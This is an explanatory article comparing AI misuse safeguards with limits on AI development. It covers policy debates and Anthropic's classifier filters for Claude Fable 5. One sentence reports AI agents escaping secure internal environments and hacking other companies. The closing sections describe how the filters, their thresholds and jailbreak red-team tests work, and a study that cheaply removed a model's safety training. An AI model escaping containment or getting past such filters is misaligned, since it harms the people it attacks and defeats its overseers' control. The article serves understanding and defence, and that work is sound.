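# Safeguards against malicious use of AI, compared with limits on AI development

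## Two ways to reduce harm from malicious use of AI

Malicious use of AI, or misuse for short, means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Governments and AI companies can try to reduce that harm in two ways. Misuse safeguards make malicious use harder, easier to detect or less damaging while still allowing other uses. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. Development limits stop, slow or cap the building of more capable AI systems, regardless of what people would have used them for. The two can coexist, and many people want both. They conflict when someone cites good safeguards as a reason not to limit development, or bad ones as a reason to limit it.

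### What counts as malicious use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that whether an outcome is harmful is a value judgment, so they consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn.

Many examples of malicious use involve hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which people tried to use the company's Claude models maliciously. According to the news site CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. AI is also used to make sexual images of people. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that uses neural networks to remove people's clothing in photographs.

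The biology example is harder to classify. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but also to a more dangerous virus. The research is therefore dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. If the applicant only wanted a vaccine, the request wasn't misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition. A company can't tell from the request what the applicant intends, and much of the burden that safeguards place on honest users comes from this uncertainty.

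Some AI harm involves no malicious user. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, separates malicious use from malfunctions and from effects on society at large, such as lost jobs. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Vetting customers would not have helped, because the problem was the agents' own behaviour.

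### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell break a misuse of AI into a sequence of steps, which they call the Misuse Chain, and look for ways to intervene at each one. An attacker first gains the capability to do harm and then uses it. The harm reaches people by some route, and society then responds.

The first way to reduce harm is to limit the capabilities available to malicious users. A company can train a model to be bad at the harmful task, filter its answers, or refuse service to people it distrusts. Governments can restrict access to the computer chips needed to build a capable model. Interventions can also target capabilities other than AI. Someone who has used AI to design a toxin still needs the ingredients to make it, and the controls attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention deal mostly with chemicals and much less with information about them.

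After someone misuses AI, others can still limit the damage. Social media platforms can find a sexual deepfake and stop it from spreading. Mail filters can catch spear phishing, which is fraudulent mail tailored to one recipient, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People who favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, like such filters because they can work regardless of the attacker's tool.

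The response stage covers punishment, compensation and learning from the incident. Courts can convict the person who made the deepfake. Institutions can also fix the weakness that an incident exposed. In 2019, for example, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on its Medicaid programme. The US federal government's comment portal later added tests to screen out bots, partly in response.

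Measures at one stage can support measures at another. If a company logs its model's outputs or puts an invisible watermark in its images, platforms can recognise the images later and the police can trace them, though this does not stop anyone from making them.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain, because more facts are available by then. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the engineer who protects it, but after a break-in the intent is clear. For some harms, however, acting afterwards is too late. Their shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives three conditions that favour restricting a capability early: the potential harm is especially large, measures at later stages do not work well enough alone, and there is a known way to restrict the capability without affecting much legitimate use.

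### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they propose to assess it with two ratios. The Value Ratio compares how much harm the misuses do with how much good the uses do, before anyone intervenes:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

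The Targetedness Ratio describes the intervention, and compares its grip on misuse with its grip on legitimate use:

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\text{\% of misuses caught}}{\text{\% of uses wrongly caught}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{average effect on a caught use}}$$

(One sentence of the paper turns the Targetedness Ratio upside down. The formula and the later discussion both treat a higher number as better, and only that version makes sense in what follows.)

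The product of the two is the harm that the intervention prevents divided by the benefit that it destroys. Anderljung and Hazell do not name a threshold, but 1 is the natural one, because above 1 the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test separates a narrow restriction from a broad one. Suppose an AI model for biologists receives a million legitimate requests a year, each worth 10 dollars to the person asking, and 100 malicious ones, each with an expected harm of 20,000 dollars. The legitimate requests are worth 10 million dollars and the malicious ones have an expected harm of 2 million dollars, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. The developer is considering either a narrow filter that blocks only requests for help making a known pathogen more dangerous, or a broad rule that blocks every question about viruses and bacteria. Assume that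 blocking a request removes all of its value or harm, so the second half of the Targetedness Ratio is 1.

| Invented figures | Narrow filter | Broad refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses caught | 80% | 95% |
| Legitimate uses blocked | 1% | 60% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 80 | about 1.6 |
| Harm prevented | 1.6 million dollars | 1.9 million dollars |
| Benefit lost | 0.1 million dollars | 6 million dollars |
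| Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio | 16 | about 0.3 |

The narrow filter passes easily and the broad refusal fails, even though the broad refusal catches more attackers.

If each misuse were ten times as harmful, at 200,000 dollars, the broad refusal would score about 3.2 and pass, but that score compares it with doing nothing. Compared with the narrow filter, it stops 15 more misuses, preventing 3 million dollars of harm, but blocks another 5.9 million dollars of legitimate use. It is the better choice only if the expected harm of a single misuse exceeds roughly 393,000 dollars. The expected harm is probably lower than that for a stolen password and vastly higher for an engineered pandemic, so two people who agree about how well a filter works can still disagree about whether to use the broad refusal. Nobody has good numbers for the rare catastrophic cases, and Anderljung and Hazell list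 empirical estimates of the tradeoff as future research.

The score also depends on the second half of the Targetedness Ratio, which the example set to 1. If half of the blocked attackers get the same help from another model, the average effect on misuse falls by half, and so does the score. The value of one company's safeguard therefore depends on what other companies offer.

### The forms a safeguard can take

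Most of what AI companies do to prevent misuse falls under five practices described in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper. The report covers the most serious cases, such as non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the same techniques can be used against lesser harms.

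Two of the practices change the model itself. In data filtering, the developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists this among measures that limit what a model knows or can do. In post-training, the developer trains the model further after its initial training, often on examples of how to answer irresponsible requests, until it declines them. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that this also tends to make the model refuse some harmless requests.

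Monitoring and access control govern how a model is used without changing the model itself. Monitoring usually relies on safety classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag those in a prohibited category. The company may block the answer, and it may warn, restrict or ban a user whose account repeatedly triggers the classifier. Monitoring somewhat reduces users' privacy. Access control determines who may use a model or some of its capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum points out that automated detection works against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as well as against malicious users, so a company's defences against the two kinds of harm overlap even though the harms are defined separately.

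The fifth practice is pre-deployment evaluation, in which testers measure what dangerous help a model could give before it is released. Evaluation does not block misuse by itself, but the developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, on what conditions, and with which of the other safeguards.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks on safeguards have become harder but still sometimes succeed, and that layering several safeguards makes a system more robust. Layers are hard to keep in place on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot monitor its use or recall it. Users can switch off its filters and can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Clifford, writing about models of the GPT-4 generation, cites a study that undid the safety training of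 Meta's Llama models for under $200.

Other measures lie outside the AI system. Companies that synthesise chemicals or DNA can screen their orders, software makers can patch vulnerabilities, platforms can take down harmful images, and legislators can make the misuse a crime. These measures still offer some protection when all of a model's safeguards have failed, or when the attacker's model never had any.

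### From punishing an act to forbidding a model

The main policies fall roughly on a line, according to how early they intervene:

1. Punish the person who did the harm.
2. Harden the likely targets, so that an attack achieves less.
3. Filter and monitor a model that is open to everyone.
4. Reserve the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users.
5. Keep the weights of powerful models from spreading, by guarding them against theft and limiting open release.
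6. Deny certain countries or buyers the computing power to build such models themselves.
7. Forbid a company to release a particular model.
8. Forbid anyone to train it.

Misuse safeguards include punishment, hardening society against misuse, filters and vetting, while a ban on training is a limit on development. Most policies between the two are forms of nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond the few who have it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends both safeguards and nonproliferation measures, including criminal sanctions, hardening society, limits on open release of the most powerful models, and government action to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters.

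The word comes from nuclear policy, which Anderljung and Hazell use as a comparison to explain when restricting access makes sense. A country can hardly defend itself against a nuclear weapon, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation. Because the later stages of the Misuse Chain are so weak, states try to keep others from getting the weapon at all. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that the same reasoning partly explains why the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

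Nonproliferation resembles a misuse safeguard in that the capability still exists and approved people keep using it. For everyone else, it works more like a development limit. A laboratory that cannot buy chips cannot build the model, even if its plans are harmless, while its competitor in a favoured country still can. A ban on release also combines features of both approaches. The public does not get the model, but the company has already built it and may keep using it internally.

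How early a policy acts is a poor guide to how much it harms legitimate users. Banning the development of DeepNude and similar programs is the earliest possible intervention, but it does little harm to legitimate users because these programs have hardly any. The broad refusal in the invented example acts later and harms legitimate users far more.

### When safeguards complement limits, and when they replace them

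A limit on future models would leave current ones available, and criminals already use them. According to Ortutay, only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an attempt to copy a model's capabilities, involved the company's newest and most powerful models. A cap on more powerful models would not have affected the other cases, so people who want a cap still need safeguards for existing models.

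The dependence can also go in the other direction. Clifford argues that if a model becomes dangerous enough for a single misuse to be catastrophic, developers perhaps should not release it until safeguards are more reliable. Delaying release gives developers time to improve the safeguards. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) discusses advanced AI generally. The paper distinguishes "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, from both progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk. On that view, the better people become at building AI safely, the less restraint they need.

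Taken further, the same logic makes safeguards a replacement for limits on AI development. Clifford says that better safeguards could prevent future roadblocks to innovation. A biosecurity director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, interpreted Anthropic's report in a similar way. The organisation's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) argues that the risks remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments invest in safeguards, and that dual-use risk is no reason to stop research. This conclusion is fair for the attempts that Anthropic caught but weaker for misuse in general, since the report cannot include the attempts that Anthropic missed.

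Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives another argument against replacement. Controls on which models a company may deploy do not address its research. If the company has poor security, thieves could steal a new training method and use it to do harm, even if the company itself never built a dangerous model.

Misuse is also only one reason people give for limiting development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper on how governments could enforce a halt, lists four: malicious use, loss of human control over AI, war, and extreme concentration of power. Even perfect misuse safeguards would not address the other three. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research paused as soon as possible, chiefly because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent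 AI share human aims, a problem that better filters would not solve. Lifland is responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the nonproliferation ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

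## The argument for targeted controls and resilience, and the replies

Many people who take malicious use of AI seriously oppose heavy government restrictions on AI developers. They argue that each AI capability gets cheaper and spreads, so restricting developers only delays malicious people from getting it, and that the restrictions burden many people who have harmed nobody. They would rather see governments limit attackers' access to the other things they need, such as materials and poorly protected targets, and strengthen society's defences. Most of them are arguing against nonproliferation, and only part of their argument applies to a halt in development.

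### How fast capabilities spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that the world's best AI model keeps getting more expensive to train, but once a company has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

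Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Knowing how close anyone is to human-level AI is a frontier target, and a government can pursue it by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Keeping novices from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target. To meet it, a government has to restrict one level of skill wherever it appears, which is in more places every year.

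*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to illustrate how the cost of developing a given AI capability falls. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. One model's price history can't establish that rate, but even at half the pace, the cost would fall to $1 million after eight years.

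Nuclear weapons did not follow this pattern. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a bomb requires enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Even with that advantage, nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

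Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best ones, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), accepts this but cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and says Chinese companies may eventually learn to make such chips themselves. It argues that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up but can't stop the technology from spreading, partly because people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely.

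Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw the opposite lesson from uranium. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, to stop the weights of dangerous models from getting out, and to rely on technical safeguards in the models people can use. They aim these measures at terrorists and other rogue actors, and propose a separate policy of deterrence for rival great powers. Focusing on rogue actors makes the task easier, since a terrorist group can't finance a frontier model. It can download one, though, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rule out open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

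The evidence on hacking favours Toner. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute tested no other skills, and a developer can try to leave a dangerous subject out of an open model, so biological knowledge may not spread at the same speed.

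### What defenders can do with the delay

Some advocates of open-source AI argue only that governments shouldn't impose restrictions, because restrictions are oppressive and don't work. Toner replies that this leaves the danger unaddressed. She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

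For hacking, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Several of these measures don't involve AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list as a sketch.

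Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, so that a capability becomes widely available later, and evaluators can lengthen it by forecasting the capability better, so that preparation starts sooner. Suppose a leading model learns to break into a certain kind of hospital equipment, an open-weight model can do the same six months later, and hospitals need 15 months to replace the equipment. The hospitals will be exposed for nine months. If evaluators had predicted the skill five months ahead and the open-weight developer had waited another four months, the hospitals would have had the 15 months they needed. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every hospital starts work on the day of the warning.

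Hospitals and governments rarely move that fast. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one biological danger, AI help for novices who want to make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little about resilience since then. They call the policy response "underwhelming" and blame the many points at which someone can block a decision under American procedure. The federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency rules, which both sides support.

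Some of this work has begun. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) mentions a societal resilience programme at the UK AI Security Institute and a US policy that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, warned that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism might be especially crucial "in the coming months", which leaves little time to set up new programmes.

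In computer security, defenders have used the time unevenly. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), new models have sped up the discovery of software flaws since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but repairs have not kept pace. The delay does not make software safer if its known flaws remain unfixed.

The short lag between frontier models and open release is a problem for both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan say that if nonproliferation can delay access by only a few months, governments should urgently invest in resilience. But defenders would then have only those few months to prepare. Toner acknowledges this, and expects that adaptation may fail to prevent catastrophic attacks if several new threats arrive together or the necessary changes prove too hard. She still prefers adaptation to a long attempt to restrict access, and she accepts limited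 delays to open release because they give defenders more time.

The falling cost of a fixed capability is a weaker argument against limits on the frontier, and Toner says her argument does not apply there. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might reduce the number of companies or countries able to assemble hundreds of thousands. A limit that delayed a dangerous capability would also delay its spread, and society would benefit if it used forecasts to prepare during that time. But if the limit lasted for many years, cheaper training would force governments to apply it to smaller and smaller developers.

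### Who bears the burden

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). The earlier essay compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society through slow adoption and ordinary regulation. Thompson praises it highly and asks what follows if it is wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he answers that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. Thompson thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

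Thompson doesn't say exactly what the rules would be, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply their own account of an extraordinary intervention. They give it three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone anticipates and nobody has yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
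- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call chip export controls modest. They object to licences for capable models and restrictions on open weights, which they think serious enforcement would require. They also fear that these powers would be permanent, since AI won't be the last dual-use digital technology.

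Kapoor and Narayanan cite two precedents. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. The US government also tried to restrict encryption, arguing that it would hide criminals from the police. It imposed export controls, proposed a back door for itself in encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a counterexample, in which terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that the public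 accepted.

The encryption case is good evidence that governments can misjudge a useful technology, but weaker evidence about AI models that could help with an engineered pandemic. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and encrypting a message doesn't by itself enable a terrorist to kill more people. The bomb-making case is closer, but a bomb does its damage in one place, while a pathogen can spread. Neither precedent shows how a government should treat a tool that mostly does good and might, very rarely, help someone kill millions.

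The three marks also partly fit some of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders. If a government made screening compulsory, the rule would have two of the three marks, because it would act before any attack and burden DNA companies and biologists who had done nothing wrong. Screening seems easier to accept than a licence for every capable model mainly because it interferes with so little legitimate work, which is what Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio measures.

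If developers can't foresee what their models will be able to do, as Thompson argues, Toner's buffer shrinks, because nobody can prepare for a specific attack that no one has forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that resilience is meant for unexpected shocks. A hospital with backup power, for example, can survive a power cut from any cause. Unpredictability could also justify almost any rule, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether people who favour restrictions would require approval for every new model, or control the movement of researchers between countries. Unpredictability best supports testing each model before release, to which Kapoor and Narayanan hardly object.

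### Blocking attackers outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build safety into a model, because the model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster. The fraud may be apparent only from how several steps fit together, and the model may be given just one of them. They argue that the better defences are mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and trained staff. The email example suits their case because the request is so ordinary, and safeguards in the model can do more where few honest people need the same help.

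Bernardi and colleagues offer a more general method. They distinguish capability-modifying interventions, which affect what AI developers build and who gets it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Adaptation takes three forms, and their paper applies them to fraudulent email and to attacks on infrastructure:

| Form of adaptation | What it reduces | Fraudulent email to a company's staff | Attack on a power grid |
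|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make staff contact details harder to find | Agree internationally on how to catch and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | The initial harm | Train staff and flag suspicious mail | Find and patch flaws with AI |
| Remedy | The damage that follows | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

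Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They warn that this process of adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. Their recommendations include staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually so that others have time to adapt.

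Computer security is the best historical example for the defence side. When worms began to spread through networks, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released patches more reliably. Governments did not restrict access to the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automatic tools for finding flaws have outperformed humans for years and are free to download. These tools helped defenders because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. But the transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

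Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects defenders to do well again because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. If companies withhold their best models, defenders lose a tool, while attackers can use open-weight models that nobody monitors. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted defenders early access to its model, aiming to keep the benefit to defense without opening the model to everyone.

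Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a more mixed forecast by the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, but also to help them design less vulnerable systems. Which effect is larger probably depends on the organisation. A software company can use AI to find and fix a flaw the same day, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff has to wait for the fix and then install it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they want public investment in their security.

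Biology is harder for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker with AI still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people don't get from text. Governments can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that a released pathogen copies itself while a vaccine takes time to develop, and that many viruses still have no cure. They would let dual-use technology spread widely where it favours defence, and restrict it where it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

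A study by RAND, an American research institute, supports them on the balance between attack and defence. It found five asymmetries in biology, four of which favour attackers, according to Moulange in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises the same study, says the exception is access to resources, and warns that this advantage for defenders may soon shift as the technology becomes more accessible. Kapoor and Narayanan's plan relies heavily on this advantage because it works by keeping materials and equipment away from attackers.

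Still, some defences can work before a cure exists. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiled masks would slow the spread of many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has identified. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government could justify them without settling how dangerous AI is.

### Facts and values in the dispute

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how fast a capability spreads, although the answer changes with every release and may differ between hacking and biology. The balance between attack and defence is harder to measure because people use the term to mean different things, including the damage an attack does and the effort it takes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends asking whether and how AI shifts the balance. Governments will want to shift it towards defence whichever side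 is ahead.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the decision to release a model depend partly on a society's defences. The same model can pose an acceptable risk to a society with strong defences and an unacceptable one to a society without them. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that governments that do not invest in resilience may be forced into nonproliferation. Both consider nonproliferation more burdensome and less effective than resilience.

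Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't think a cost-benefit calculation can account for violating that principle. Someone who agrees with them on every fact might still favor restricting a model for six months if that postponed even a small chance of a pandemic.

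How much evidence a government should require before acting also depends partly on values. Narayanan and Kapoor object that probability estimates for AI catastrophes are little more than personal judgments, since there are no similar past events to learn from. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. That is enough reason for a cautious person to act, but not for someone who wants demonstrated harm before the state restricts people who have done nothing wrong.

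The two approaches also differ in who pays. Restrictions on models cost AI companies and their users. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this is morally satisfying, because the companies create the risk. Resilience costs the companies little, but taxpayers, hospitals and DNA suppliers have to pay for it. A government could tax AI companies to fund better defences, which would make them bear some of the cost without restricting any model.

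Some of the disagreement arises because people don't state their real concerns. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, are at least as worried about losing control of AI as about terrorists, and expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would be needed only briefly. They want to delay open release by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models and give defenders time. Toner's position isn't very different, but she thinks these advocates damage their credibility by presenting the policy as a permanent defence against terrorism.

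## Filtering a model's answers: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. It had given the first model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to vetted defenders. Anthropic said its filters were now strong enough to allow a public release. Vetted partners got the same underlying model with some filters lifted, under the name Mythos 5. If the filters work, a company can release a model it would otherwise have to withhold.

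### What happens to a request

Suppose a network engineer asks Fable 5 to write a working attack on a flaw in her company's server, to find out how urgent the repair is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes two checks on requests about hacking. The first is a probe that screens all traffic. It is a very small classifier that runs on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, itself a language model, and the two scores together determine whether the system blocks the request.

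The system would probably block this request, since a criminal could send the same words. In the Claude app, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and she sees a notice about the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests. Opus also has its own filters, so she may need to apply to Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that software that calls Fable 5 directly receives only a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback.

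Besides hacking, the filters at launch caught most requests about biology and chemistry, some requests about building frontier AI models, and attempts at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless.

For hacking, Anthropic has published a list of what it wants the filter to do:

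| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing attacks on known flaws, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

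The engineer's request falls in the second row. Anthropic blocks much of the third row as a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous one is less likely to be answered. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would block many harmless requests.

### How Anthropic trains the filters

The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each filter starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the filter should allow and block. For example, it should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Without the list of allowed subjects, the filter blocks too much.

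The researchers then generate training data with a language model that has not had the usual training to refuse. It writes questions in every category of the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them, and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks. Finally, they train another language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, adding ordinary questions so that it learns not to flag them.

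Users see an answer appear a few words at a time, so the filter can't wait until the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), the 2025 filter estimates

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:k})$$

which is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given its first *k* tokens. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. A lower threshold catches more attacks and interrupts more honest users, so when Anthropic chooses a threshold it is choosing a point on Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

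The first filters judged questions and answers separately, and red-teamers found ways to exploit this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained a classifier that reads both together. It was harder to defeat but needed 50% more computing than the older pair, so they put a probe in front of it. The probe only takes a weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed, which costs almost nothing. For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines the two raw scores:

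$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

These weights are from the version that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. In that version, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The probe can raise many false alarms without disturbing users because the second stage dismisses most of them. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is harder to get past than either alone.

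Fable 5's hacking filter follows this design. Anthropic trained it on forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps, because those would let an attacker work at scale.

### What Anthropic's own tests found

Most of these tests look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one leaked answer is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of succeeding at ten independent steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would get detailed answers at nearly every step.

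| Test | Effort | Result | Requests refused | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | Nobody got all ten answers | About 44% of all traffic | High |
| Improved version, 2025 | 10,000 machine-written attacks | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 23.7% |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not reported | Not reported |
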